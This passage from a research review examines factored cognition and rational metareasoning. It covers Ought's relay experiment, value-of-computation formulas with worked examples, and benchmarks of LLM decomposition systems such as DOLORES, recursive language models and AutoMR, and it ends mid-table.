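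Ought drew similar advice from the sessions. It suggested that players spend part of their turn planning the next player's turn, write tests for subproblems, and keep a list of tasks that marks which ones are ready to start. It also found that a group did better when its members did not each try to make as much direct progress as possible, and that players usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this. Some players reasoned explicitly about strategy by labeling their notes so that later players, who could not ask them questions, could tell what to skip.

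The relay suggests that a written strategy helps when work changes hands. The only evidence is what players and organizers noticed, since Ought did not compare chains told to leave a next step with chains that weren't. Problems with an obvious next step may also just be easier.

The low number of solutions is hard to interpret. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems is 72 minutes per problem, which is about what one person might have needed without any handoffs. Even a relay only two or three times slower than a single programmer would have left most of the problems unsolved. Ought also noted that some players could not have solved the problems on their own, and that players working with strangers couldn't be sure the code they inherited was free of bugs. The chain of 41 players is stronger evidence against the relay, because those players spent nearly seven hours on the kind of problem that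 should take one person an hour and a half at most. When asked what the experiment had shown about factored cognition, Goldhaber said there was not much to conclude, since the problems, the teams or the software could each have been at fault.

Wentworth drew a firmer conclusion after hearing from a participant that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. But Goldhaber and Evans describe at least one success in which players quickly built on each other's work until they had the answer. Only four problems were solved in total, which is too few to tell which pattern is typical.

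The relay also could not test Ought's argument directly, because all the players could see the whole problem, so nobody worked on an isolated sub-question, and no chain began with a question about which approach to take. The experiment is more relevant to Harth's point about the effort of putting one's understanding into writing, which was high for untrained players with ten minutes each.

### Strategies that nobody states

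Ought's argument, even if sound, shows that a capable system must be able to find new methods, but not that it must search for them in words. Someone deciding whether to buy popcorn at the movies might remember the last bucket, imagine the line or compare prices, but would rarely deliberate about which of these to do. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* treats this choice as something a neural network can learn to make internally, and notes that working out the best strategy takes so much computation that a founder of the field abandoned the attempt. A trained network has already done most of this computation before it encounters a new problem, whereas a tree with meta-questions has to repeat it each time.

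People also regulate their thinking without putting it into words. Shea describes "procedural" metacognition, in which a feeling about a piece of reasoning, such as a sense that something is off, changes how the reasoning goes. The thinker doesn't need a concept of confidence or accuracy to do this.

Even deliberate meta-reasoning may be less systematic in people than it seems. The philosophers Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers argued in 2012 that humans have no dedicated faculty for it. They think people rely on a patchwork of self-management habits, learned from experience and culture, that use mental abilities which evolved for other purposes. *Knowing Ourselves Together* supports the cultural part of this account, proposing that learning from other people shapes metacognition more than anything else does, although infants may inherit a basic implicit form.

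If Fletcher and Carruthers are right, a system could perhaps reach human-level judgment about strategy with enough good habits, even without a general procedure for choosing methods. This would suit Shah's proposal, in which designers develop a way of working once and give it to every copy. The habits would help less on problems unlike any they came from, which are the problems Ought's argument is about.

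Habits are also less useful for coordinating separate workers. According to *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, implicit metacognition controls processes within one mind, while explicit metacognition lets several people coordinate theirs. The relay players needed the explicit kind, because any plan they didn't write down was lost at the next handoff. Copies of a single model share whatever habits their training gave them, so they may all divide a product in the same way without being told. But they don't share what one copy has just discovered about the current problem, such as that an approach has failed, unless that copy puts it in a message.

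In a 2026 comparison, Dahal and colleagues found that explicit control produced better answers on average than direct control. Ought had a further reason to want explicit control, which applies even if the answers are no better. People can object to a bad plan before the system carries it out only if they can read the plan, and they can't read a strategy that exists only in a network's weights.

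## What a computation is worth, and what it costs to find out

Reasoning about strategy uses calls that could have gone to the problem itself. Those calls are wasted if a worker only has to add three numbers, but a worker who multiplies two 1,024-digit numbers without first asking for an approach may waste far more. Rational metareasoning, a branch of decision theory, offers a way to tell such cases apart. It treats each piece of reasoning as an action that is worth taking only if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the time and computation it uses.

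James Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good each proposed this in 1968. Good proposed it as a way to control the search in chess programs. Two groups developed it further in the late 1980s. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied it to urgent medical decisions, and *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) applied it to the board game Othello.

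### The value of computation

Suppose a system must choose one of several options, and *U*(*a*) is what it currently expects option *a* to be worth. If it carries out a computation *c* and then acts, the value of that computation is

VOC(*c*) = E[max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a* | result of *c*)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a*) − cost(*c*).

The first term is the expected worth of the best option once the result is known, averaged over the possible results. The second is the worth of the best option now. In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, Liu (1999) notes the simplifying assumption that the last term, the cost, depends only on how long the computation takes.

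For example, a system might choose between approach A, which is worth 60, and approach B, which is worth 80 with probability 0.25 and 40 otherwise. B is worth 50 on average, so if the system has to choose immediately, it takes A. If it first finds out what B is worth, it takes B when B is worth 80 and A otherwise. Its expected result is then 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60 = 65, which is 5 better than taking A immediately. The computation has a net value of 3 if it uses resources worth 2, but −1 if it uses resources worth 6, in which case the system should just take A.

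All of the improvement comes from the one case in four in which the system switches from A to B. Suppose instead that B is worth either 58 or 40. The system is still uncertain about B, but it will take A whatever the result, so the computation doesn't improve the choice and its value is minus its cost. A computation is worth doing only if some possible result would change what the system does.

Horvitz and colleagues illustrate this with a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. Doctors should put her on a ventilator only if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. A program computes upper and lower bounds on that probability, and the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and after 72 seconds the bounds are 0.45 and 0.70. The whole range is above the threshold, so halving the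 gap again would not change the treatment, and the patient's risk of cardiac arrest would grow during the delay. In their sample cases, the program could determine whether the probability was above or below the threshold well before it finished computing the probability.

Thinking can't improve a decision by more than knowing everything relevant would. In the first example that limit is 5, however cleverly the system investigates B. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows that, under the best possible policy, the average number of computations is therefore at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each step of investigating B costs 0.5, the system should take no more than 10 steps on average. A single run can take longer, and in some problems there is no limit on its length, because the evidence for and against an option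 can keep canceling out.

### When to stop, and with which method

Many computations improve an answer gradually, so the decision is when to stop. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider an answer whose worth after *t* seconds is 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, where *k* is the rate of improvement, and a fixed cost *c* for each second of delay. The system should stop when another second would add less than it costs, which happens at

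*t*\* = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*.

For *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. If the penalty for delay, *c*, doubles, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02.

Horvitz (1990) shows in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* that the choice of method can also depend on the penalty for delay. He finds the best stopping time for each method and then compares the results. Suppose a second method improves ten times as fast, but its answers are never worth more than 0.3. At the lower penalty its net value is 0.18, so the slow method is better. At the higher penalty its net value is 0.11, against 0.02 for the slow method. A system that always used the method with the best final answers would therefore choose badly when the penalty for delay was high.

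Real computations rarely follow such a smooth curve, so Horvitz replaces it with a probability distribution over the results a method might reach in a given time. The distribution could come from test runs, theory or an engineer who knows the method well.

### Ten calls for two parts

The same reasoning applies to a budget that a system has to divide. Suppose it has ten calls for two subproblems and must solve both. One call solves the easy part with probability 0.8 and the hard part with probability 0.1. Failures are independent, and the system can recognize them. If *a* calls go to the easy part and *b* to the hard part, the chance of solving both is

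(1 − 0.2<sup>*a*</sup>)(1 − 0.9<sup>*b*</sup>).

An even split, with five calls for each part, succeeds only 41% of the time, because the easy part needs far fewer calls and the hard part needs more. The best split gives two calls to the easy part and eight to the hard part, and it succeeds 55% of the time.

If the system doesn't know which part is hard, the best it can do is split its calls evenly between the two parts. It could instead use some of its calls to find out, perhaps by asking a worker to compare them.

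| What the system does | Calls for the easy part | Calls for the hard part | Chance of solving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits evenly without finding out | 5 | 5 | 41% |
| Knows already which part is hard | 2 | 8 | 55% |
| Uses two calls to find out | 2 | 6 | 45% |
| Uses three calls to find out | 2 | 5 | 39% |

If getting the information took no calls, it would raise the chance of success by 14 percentage points. If it took two calls, the gain would be 4 points, and if it took three, the system would do slightly worse than without the information.

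These figures assume that the system fixes the split in advance, as it must if all the calls run at the same time. If it can see whether each call worked before making the next, it can keep calling on whatever is still unsolved. This succeeds 60% of the time, which is better than the best fixed split. The system doesn't need to know which part is hard, because both parts need solving and the order doesn't change the total number of calls. Using calls to find out would therefore waste them. Ought's budgets allow this approach because workers get unused calls back. A worker can allow nine of her ten calls for the first sub-question and use whatever is left for the second. However, ten calls in a row take much longer than ten at once.

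### Looking one step ahead

The formula above assumes that the system acts as soon as it finishes computation *c*. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption. It makes the value of a computation much easier to estimate, because the system can ignore any computations that might follow. A system that uses this assumption runs the computation with the highest estimated value, then estimates again, and stops computing when no estimate is positive.

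This rule can make a system stop checking too early. Suppose approach B is worth 80 if it passes two independent checks, each with probability one half, and 40 otherwise, so it has a 0.25 chance of being worth 80. Each check subtracts 1 from the final result. If the first check succeeds, B's expected worth rises to 60, which is no better than A. The result of one check can't improve the decision, so its one-step value is −1, and the system takes A without checking anything. But a system that ran the first check, and then the second if B passed, would expect a result of 65, minus an average of 1.5 for the checks. That is 3.5 more than it would get by taking A immediately.

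Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favors more computation, the best policy does too, so the rule can stop too early but not too late. The rule works well when each computation adds less than the one before, and badly when several have to be combined before they change anything. This is a serious limitation for question trees, where the answer to a single sub-question often changes nothing until the others arrive.

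Russell and Wefald described the assumption as "untenable in general." Even so, their rough estimates of what a computation is worth evidently helped a great deal. Their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, and it examined far fewer positions. Icard (2014) reports in *The Algorithmic Mind* that a later version was thirteen times as efficient as the standard search.

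### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

To avoid stopping too early, a system has to plan its thinking several steps ahead. Hay and colleagues do this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. In the meta-level version, a state is what the system believes so far, and an action is either a computation or the decision to stop. A computation earns a reward of minus its cost and changes the beliefs according to its result. Stopping earns the expected worth of the best option under the current beliefs. If the system stops after *N* computations, the total it tries to maximize is

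E[max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a* | all results so far) − *cN*].

A policy for this process specifies what to do in every state of belief. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats such policies as mathematical descriptions of the strategies people use to decide and plan.

The example with two checks is small enough to solve by working backward from the end.

| What the system knows about B | Value of stopping | Value of the next check | Best action |
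|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks passed | 80 | none left | Stop and take B |
| One check passed | 60 | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 − 1 = 69 | Check |
| One check failed | 60 | 59 | Stop and take A |
| Nothing | 60 | 0.5 × 69 + 0.5 × 60 − 1 = 63.5 | Check |

The first check is worth making because it may lead to a state worth 69, which the one-step rule counts as 60.

Hay and colleagues distinguish this problem from the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, but simulating a bad option uses only computing time. Bandit algorithms therefore neglect options that currently look poor, even when learning more about them could change the decision. They also have no rule for when to stop. Programs for the board game Go had used a bandit algorithm to decide which moves to explore. Hay and colleagues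 used estimates of the value of information instead to choose the first move of each search, and let the program save unused simulations for later turns. On a small board, with 10,000 simulated games per move, the new version won up to 64% of its games against the old one.

The value of thinking about an option also depends on the alternatives. In one of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 1.75 or 0.25, and investigating either one reduces the payoff by 0.2. If there are no other options, the system should investigate option 1. Investigating option 2 would be useless, because even 0.25 beats option 1's average of 0. But if there is a third option known to be worth 1, investigating option 2 becomes the best choice, because the system can take the third option if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25. A worker therefore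 can't assign a fixed value to answering a sub-question and reuse it whenever the question comes up.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

Working backward is practical only for small problems, because the number of possible belief states grows very quickly. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three basic metareasoning problems are NP-hard. This means each is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case.

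One is dividing time among several problems. In their example, a newspaper company has a few hours before dawn to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save by working on each city's routes for any given time. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, saving 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find the best plan for six hours by extending the one for five. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

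The difficulty comes from work that starts to help only after a long time. If every hour helps less than the one before, a fast method can solve the problem exactly. The ten calls are an easy case of this kind. Giving each part one call, then adding each further call where it most raises the chance of success, leads to the split of two and eight. Conitzer and Sandholm doubt that most problems are like this, because many algorithms need a setup phase before they improve anything, and some improve again after seeming to stall.

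The other results concern uncertainty. Choosing which of several options to investigate is NP-hard even if a single test of an option reveals its value. Choosing which questions to ask about one unknown situation is harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that finds a gap in the floor, which could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. A wrong guess will destroy the robot, so it has to be certain before it goes on. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, since only that test could identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen, then choose the second test based on what it hears. Dropping something can never identify the gap by itself, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would not start with it.

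Conitzer and Sandholm add that they do not intend these results as an argument against metareasoning. The proofs concern the worst case and the best possible policy, and a system may do well with a policy that is good but not optimal.

### Deciding how to decide

Even a good policy takes effort to apply. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) examines a common class of planning problems and proves that the time needed for optimal metareasoning is at most polynomial in the time needed for planning. That is a favorable result by the usual standards of complexity theory, but the extra time is still considerable. The system therefore has to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, and that decision also takes time. This leads to an infinite regress of problems that take ever more time to solve.

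Reasoning about which method to use is sometimes worthwhile. Icard describes a scientist who must report whether a road will be icy and can attempt an exact calculation or run a rough simulation. The exact calculation has a 60% chance of being infeasible. Attempting it carries a penalty of 2.5, so attempting it without checking wastes 1.5 on average. Checking feasibility first carries a penalty of only 1, so the scientist should check before choosing a method. Under the same analysis, an immediate guess would be better if the authorities needed an answer at once.

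Horvitz and Breese study how far to go in a simpler setting, which they call the metareasoning-partition problem. The total time has three parts:

*t* = *t<sub>e</sub>* + *t<sub>m</sub>* + *t<sub>mm</sub>*,

where *t<sub>e</sub>* is the time for carrying out the solution, *t<sub>m</sub>* is the time for planning it, and *t<sub>mm</sub>* is the time for working out how long to plan. Planning makes the execution faster. The system should go on planning as long as another second of it saves more than a second of execution.

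Suppose a solver improves its answer at the rate *k* = 0.1 from the earlier example and must reach 90% of the full value. Without planning, this takes 23 seconds. If each second of planning adds 0.05 to the rate, the fastest approach is to plan for 4.8 seconds and execute for 6.8, for a total of 11.6 seconds. If the solver needs only 15% of the full value, it can finish in 1.6 seconds without planning, and any planning would increase the total time.

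Karatsuba's method of multiplication gives a similar comparison for a question tree. For two 1,024-digit numbers, it saves about 990,000 single-digit products. If asking a meta-question gave a worker a 1% chance of finding the method, it would save about 9,900 products on average, so the worker could reasonably do up to that much computation to ask it. For two four-digit numbers, the method saves only seven products, so the same 1% chance would save less than a tenth of a product on average.

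The regress stops in Horvitz and Breese's model because *t<sub>mm</sub>* is a small constant. They solve the equations in advance, so the system only has to plug in a few numbers, such as the urgency of the problem and the rate at which planning helps. Someone still has to supply those numbers, and in the multiplication example a worker would have little basis for choosing 1% over 0.01%.

Good's ideal agent finds the best deliberation for each decision, taking into account the time and computation that deliberating uses. Russell and Subramanian object in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that finding the best deliberation is often harder than solving the original problem. They avoid the regress by looking instead for the best program that a given machine can run, judged over all the situations it will face. Such a program may handle a particular problem badly, as long as no other program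 for that machine would do better overall. The designer does the computationally demanding reasoning once, in advance. Like Shah's proposal for question trees, this works less well on problems the designer did not anticipate.

### Estimates good enough to use

A practical system therefore needs an estimate of the value of computation that is better than the one-step rule's and takes little effort to produce. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy that plans any number of computations ahead but considers only one option at a time. This gives the right answer in the example with two checks, because both checks concern B. In simulated choices among 25 options, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule and several other policies. The effort it needs grows only in proportion to the number of options. However, it requires each computation to provide information about only one option, which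 is rarely the case in planning, where one fact can affect many plans.

Other systems learn from experience. Icard describes a program that chooses among three sorting methods based only on the length of the list, and sorts faster than any of the three used alone. It never calculates the value of a computation. Its rule takes almost no computation to apply, but is useless for any other choice.

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues designed a more general approach, Bayesian metalevel policy search. The benefit of a computation, before subtracting its cost, is at least the one-step value of information and at most the value of perfect information. The system calculates both bounds, along with the value of perfect information about only those facts the computation is relevant to. It estimates the computation's value as a weighted average of the three, minus a weighted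 cost. To find a good policy, the system only has to find a few good weights, which it does by trying different combinations on many practice problems.

In the example with two checks, the one-step value of the first check is 0 before costs, and the value of perfect information is 5. If each has a weight of one half, the estimated benefit is 2.5, more than the cost of 1, so the system makes the check. If B passes, the estimate rises to 10 and the system makes the second check. If B fails, the estimate is 0 and the system stops. These decisions match the ones found by working backward, but the system doesn't have to plan ahead when it makes them.

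Callaway and colleagues tested the method on choices among two to five options, with up to 24 computations before each choice. The score was the value of the chosen option minus a penalty for computation.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 |
| Neural network trained by trial and error | 0.58 |
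| Always computing as long as possible | 0.20 |

The learned weights came within 1% of the best possible score, and the method needed less than a fifth as many practice problems as the neural network. The blinkered policy did slightly better here, but the learned weights did better in planning problems, where Callaway and colleagues had to adapt the blinkered policy to make it work at all. Computing as long as possible gives the most accurate information, but it scored low because computation counts against the score.

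Callaway and colleagues then counted the time the system spent on metareasoning. In a simulated emergency, a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits. The manager has one supercomputer and must choose which city to simulate next. Using the learned weights to choose took about 0.003 seconds with 30 cities. Even when they deducted over a thousand times that from the available time, the manager lost at most one simulation. The decisions were better than when the manager divided the simulations evenly among the cities.

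The comparison favors metareasoning because a tornado simulation takes far longer than choosing which one to run. In follow-up tests, metareasoning remained useful only when the computations it controlled required substantially more computing than the metareasoning itself. Metareasoning is much harder to justify when a language model uses one call to decide whether to make another, since the first call may require as much computing as the second.

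The method also assumes that the system has an accurate model of its own computations, including how likely each result is and what it would be worth. This assumption holds for a simulation of one city, but not for a sub-question such as "What approach should we take?", because nobody can list the possible answers beforehand. Developers of language models have since based training rewards on the value of computation or prompted models to estimate it, but both approaches still depend on some measure of how much an intermediate answer helps.

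## Choosing how to divide a problem

We can compare ways of dividing a problem even though nobody can list them all in advance. The parts should be small enough for a worker to solve reliably. They should depend on each other as little as possible, because a worker who needs someone else's answer has to wait for it and understand it. There should be a dependable way to combine the answers, and finding the division should take less effort than using it saves.

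Splitting 351 × 5019 by digits does well by all these standards. Splitting 351 into factors does less well, because the second multiplication depends on the result of the first.

The standards can conflict, because smaller parts mean more answers to combine, and any of them may be wrong. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, assume that a language model's accuracy on a text of *n* tokens is

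*A*(*n*) = *A*<sub>0</sub> *ρ*<sup>*n*/*K*</sup>,

where *K* is the most text the model can take in, *A*<sub>0</sub> is its accuracy on very short texts, and *ρ* is the share of that accuracy that remains when the text is *K* tokens long. Suppose *A*<sub>0</sub> is 0.99 and *ρ* is 0.5. If the model reads *K* tokens at once, it is right about 50% of the time. If the system cuts the text into eight parts, the model is right about 91% of the time on each. When only one part matters and the system can tell which, dividing therefore raises accuracy from 50% to 91%. But when the final answer requires all eight parts to be right, the chance of success is only 46%, which is worse than not dividing at all. Roy and colleagues conclude that dividing makes accuracy fall much more slowly with length even in this worst case. Their own formula doesn't support this, since it multiplies together the accuracies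 of all the parts.

In their experiments, accuracy depended on both how a text was divided and how the partial answers were combined. They built a system that divides long texts by fixed rules, and tested it with a small model on questions that required adding up information from an entire text. It scored 48.3%. When they chose the number of parts at random, between 2 and 100, the score fell to 31.5%. When the model, rather than ordinary code, combined the partial answers, the score was 43.6% and the time per question rose from 62 seconds to 108.

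### Subgoals that make planning easier

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) include the effort of planning in their definition of a good division. Their example is someone who wants to walk from work to the post office, a trip they rarely make. They could plan the whole route, or first go to the café they visit every morning if the route from there is easier to plan.

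In their model, a task is to get from a starting place *s* to a goal *g* in as few steps as possible. A division is a set *Z* of subgoals, which are places the route may go through. Reaching a subgoal *z* from *s* has the value

*R*(*s*, *z*) = E[−(length of the route) − (time spent searching for it)].

The value of the best plan is then

*V<sub>Z</sub>*(*s*, *g*) = max<sub>*z*</sub> [*R*(*s*, *z*) + *V<sub>Z</sub>*(*z*, *g*)],

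where *z* can be any subgoal in *Z* or the goal itself, and the value at the goal is zero. People use the same subgoals for many trips, so the value of the whole division is an average over all the trips they might make:

*V*(*Z*) = Σ *p*(*s*, *g*) *V<sub>Z</sub>*(*s*, *g*).

Suppose the post office is 10 blocks away on a regular street grid, and the walker plans by considering every corner within reach. There are 221 corners within 10 blocks, so the direct plan is worth −10 − 221 = −231. If the café is 6 blocks from both the start and the post office, the walker considers 85 corners for each half of the trip, and the plan is worth −12 − 170 = −182. Going by the café is better even though the walk is two blocks longer.

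The best division also depends on how the worker searches, so a division that suits one kind of worker may be useless to another. A walker who wandered at random would lose time by aiming for the café first, because they might well reach the post office without passing the café.

Correa and colleagues tested the model on 806 people, each of whom learned to get around a map of eight connected places. The researchers drew 30 maps at random from a much larger set, because many earlier comparisons of theories had used a few maps with an obvious bottleneck, where most theories predict the same subgoal. Participants made 60 trips and saw only the connections from the place they were in. Half the trips were between neighboring places, which evened out how often people visited each place and let the researchers separate good subgoals from merely familiar ones. Participants then answered questions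 about ten trips, including which place they would set as a subgoal.

The model predicted their answers best when it assumed that people search one step ahead, then two, and so on. On the direct question about subgoals, this version scored 5,183 on a standard measure of improvement over random guessing. Two rival theories, in which people look for compact descriptions of good routes or for clusters of closely connected places, scored 3,930 and 3,679. A simple rule scored higher than all three, at 5,598. It favors places with high *betweenness centrality*, meaning that they lie on many shortest routes. The rule and the model usually pick similar places, so people may use something like the rule as a shortcut.

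These results are mainly about what people report. When several routes were equally short, the one a participant took matched the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% by chance. Correa and colleagues think the real connection may be stronger, because several minutes passed between the trips and the questions.

The model defines a good division but doesn't provide a way to find one with little computation. The 2023 journal version of *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* notes that finding the best set of subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. Calculating betweenness centrality exactly also takes a lot of computation, since it requires the shortest routes between all pairs of places. A person could estimate it by remembering which places they often pass through on good routes.

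Practice may make the estimate unnecessary. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small neural networks to find shortest routes on the same 30 maps. When several routes were equally short, the networks tended to choose the one through more central places, even though all of them had appeared equally often in training. The effect was small, but it also appeared on maps the networks had never encountered, and it was absent in networks that had learned to wander at random. A preference for good subgoals can come from learning to solve problems efficiently, without explicit reasoning about how to divide them.

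### A plan that leaves some of the planning for later

Language models have not had that kind of practice on most tasks, so another approach is to show them how people would divide a problem. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* does this with an agent called DOLORES. It uses associative steps, in which a language model answers from patterns it has learned, and formal steps, in which a computer follows exact rules. The agent has a recursive definition:

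*D*(*x*) = *E*(*m*(*x*)).

Here *x* is a task, *m* is a language model that writes a short program for it, and *E* runs the program in Python. Besides running ordinary code, the program can call a language model and *D*, which is DOLORES itself.

Suppose the task is to find the volleyball court in "the City by the Bay" where the most tournament matches needed a tie-break. The program first asks a language model to identify the city, which is an associative step. It then calls DOLORES to list the courts in San Francisco, again for each court's match scores, and once more to count the tie-breaks at each court. Finally, it picks the court with the highest count, a formal step that needs no model.

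The first program doesn't specify how to find the match scores. A new copy of DOLORES chooses to write a search query, run it, and have a language model extract the scores from the results. Another copy chooses to count tie-breaks by looking for scores of 3–2 or 2–3. The meta-reasoning is divided in the same way as the task, so no single call has to plan everything, just as no worker in one of Ought's trees plans the whole tree. In practice the recursion was shallow, with its deepest level averaging 2.9 over 14,148 runs.

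*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an older system with a similar structure. A coding session can open a child session for a subtask, and the child receives only what its parent passes on. DOLORES adds worked examples of how to divide a task. For each of four benchmarks, its designers made up two or three typical tasks and described aloud how they would solve them. They then translated these accounts into short programs, which produced 5 to 10 examples per benchmark for the model's prompt. Labels such as "lookup" restrict each copy of DOLORES to the examples relevant to its step.

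### What the examples contribute

Two of the benchmarks use invented worlds, so that a model can't answer from memory. SynthWorlds questions require linking facts from several documents, and PhantomWiki questions involve long chains of relationships, such as the friend of someone's daughter-in-law. DeepSearchQA requires research on the web, and Oolong-real requires counts and other facts from long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The researchers compared DOLORES with four other systems, including recursive language models. These are the scores, from 0 to 1, with the mid-sized model Qwen3-32B:

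| Benchmark | Best other system | DOLORES | DOLORES without examples | DOLORES with written principles instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | 0.281 | 0.346 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| PhantomWiki | 0.252 | 0.369 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| DeepSearchQA | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Oolong-real | 0.077 | 0.132 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

Across these benchmarks and three models, DOLORES beat the best other system in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 24.8%. This gain is relative. Many of the scores were low, and the average absolute gain was about 0.034. The exception was SynthWorlds with Llama 3.3 70B, where a simpler coding agent scored 0.480 and DOLORES scored 0.359.

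The researchers also report that DOLORES with an 8-billion-parameter model beat every other system with a 32-billion-parameter model in more than half the settings. Their table of scores clearly shows this on only one of four benchmarks, SynthWorlds, where the smaller model scored 0.305 against 0.281. It was just behind on Oolong-real, at 0.076 against 0.077, and well behind on the other two.

The researchers had a language model classify why other systems failed on 2,166 tasks that DOLORES solved. The systems gave up too early in 78% of the failures and made something up in 45%, with some failures involving both. In one PhantomWiki task, an agent found the right person, saw no daughter-in-law listed on his page, and stopped. DOLORES looked up his son, then the son's wife, and then her friend. Another task was to find the percentage of dice rolls in a set of game transcripts that were fours.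 A recursive language model counted the digit 4 throughout the text and answered 8%. DOLORES split the transcripts into eight episodes, had the model count the rolls in each, and combined the counts to get the correct answer, 2%. Because the analysis included only tasks that DOLORES solved, it doesn't measure how often DOLORES makes the same mistakes.

DOLORES also used 12.9 times as many tokens on average. To check whether this explained the gain, the researchers ran the strongest other system 3 to 10 times per task, matching the token use, and took the most common answer. That changed its scores by at most 0.024, so repeating a flawed approach evidently doesn't help much. DOLORES stayed ahead on all four benchmarks, though its lead on SynthWorlds was small (0.346 to 0.337).

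The examples made the largest difference. Without them, DOLORES did worse than the best other system on every benchmark, even though it could still write programs and call itself. Replacing the examples with general advice on how to divide a task lowered the scores slightly further. Some of the drop may have occurred because the examples also show the model how to write programs for DOLORES. But the results provide no evidence that these models could divide the tasks well on their own. People had done much of the meta-reasoning beforehand, and the models adapted it to new questions.

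The comparison with other systems is also less even than it looks, because on DeepSearchQA and Oolong-real DOLORES had examples written for the benchmark, while the other systems had only their standard prompts. The researchers acknowledge that DOLORES can't handle a new field whose problems need to be divided very differently until someone with a good understanding of both the field and the system writes suitable examples.

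### When the model divides the problem itself

Stronger models may need less help dividing a problem. Recursive language models are a good test of this, because they leave the division almost entirely to the model. The model starts with the question's length, a short excerpt and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code, the system runs it, and the model gets back a shortened version of the output. This repeats until the code stores a final answer. The code can call a language model inside a loop, so a few lines can start thousands of sub-calls.

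*Deep Reasoning* classifies this method as one that fixes the division in advance. That describes its usual behavior of cutting a long text into chunks, but the model can write any program, so it isn't limited to a fixed division.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model chooses well on LongCoT-mini, a set of difficult problems whose parts depend on each other. They ran GPT-5.2 alone, as a recursive language model, and as a recursive language model with hints about how to divide the problems.

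| Field | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, no hints | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In logic and chess, the model did much better with code and sub-calls, even without hints. In mathematics and computer science, it did far worse with the same tools until it got hints on how to use them. The model and tools were the same with and without hints, so how the model divided the problems probably accounts for most of the difference. A test that swaps planners while keeping the solver fixed would better separate the effects of planning and solving.

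On a task that required adding up information from a long text, Zhang and colleagues found that runs often recovered from a bad start, but the first division still had an important effect on the result. Example runs in the prompt improved both the first division and the final score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. This is more encouraging than the results for DOLORES, whose examples closely resembled the test questions.

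As with the café and the random walker, the right way to divide a problem depends on the solver, so different models need different advice. A prompt that worked for GPT-5 led Qwen3-Coder to start thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks, until Zhang and colleagues added a warning against using too many.

### Searching for a structure automatically

People wrote the hints and examples in these systems, but a program can also learn which structures work. *Searching Meta Reasoning Skeleton to Guide LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes a reasoning process as a graph, or *skeleton*. Each node is a step, and each connection is labeled with one of seven strategies: continue, reflect, explore, decompose, summarize, recall or answer. A step can draw on several earlier ones, so the skeleton can represent a single line of reasoning, a tree or a more complicated structure.

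A small network builds the skeleton as the language model reasons. Before each step, it decides which earlier steps to use and what to do with them. If it selects no earlier steps, the language model gives its final answer. The network learns by trial and error from whether the answers are correct, while the language model stays the same. The network adds little computation because it uses information the language model has already produced.

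The researchers compared this method, AutoMR, with two simpler versions. One uses the same skeleton for every question in a benchmark. The other chooses a skeleton for each question but doesn't change it once the reasoning starts. The table gives the percentage of questions that two 3-billion-parameter models answered correctly.

| How the system chooses the skeleton | Mathematics, Llama | Mathematics, Qwen | Science, Llama | Science, Qwen |
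|---|---|---|---|---|
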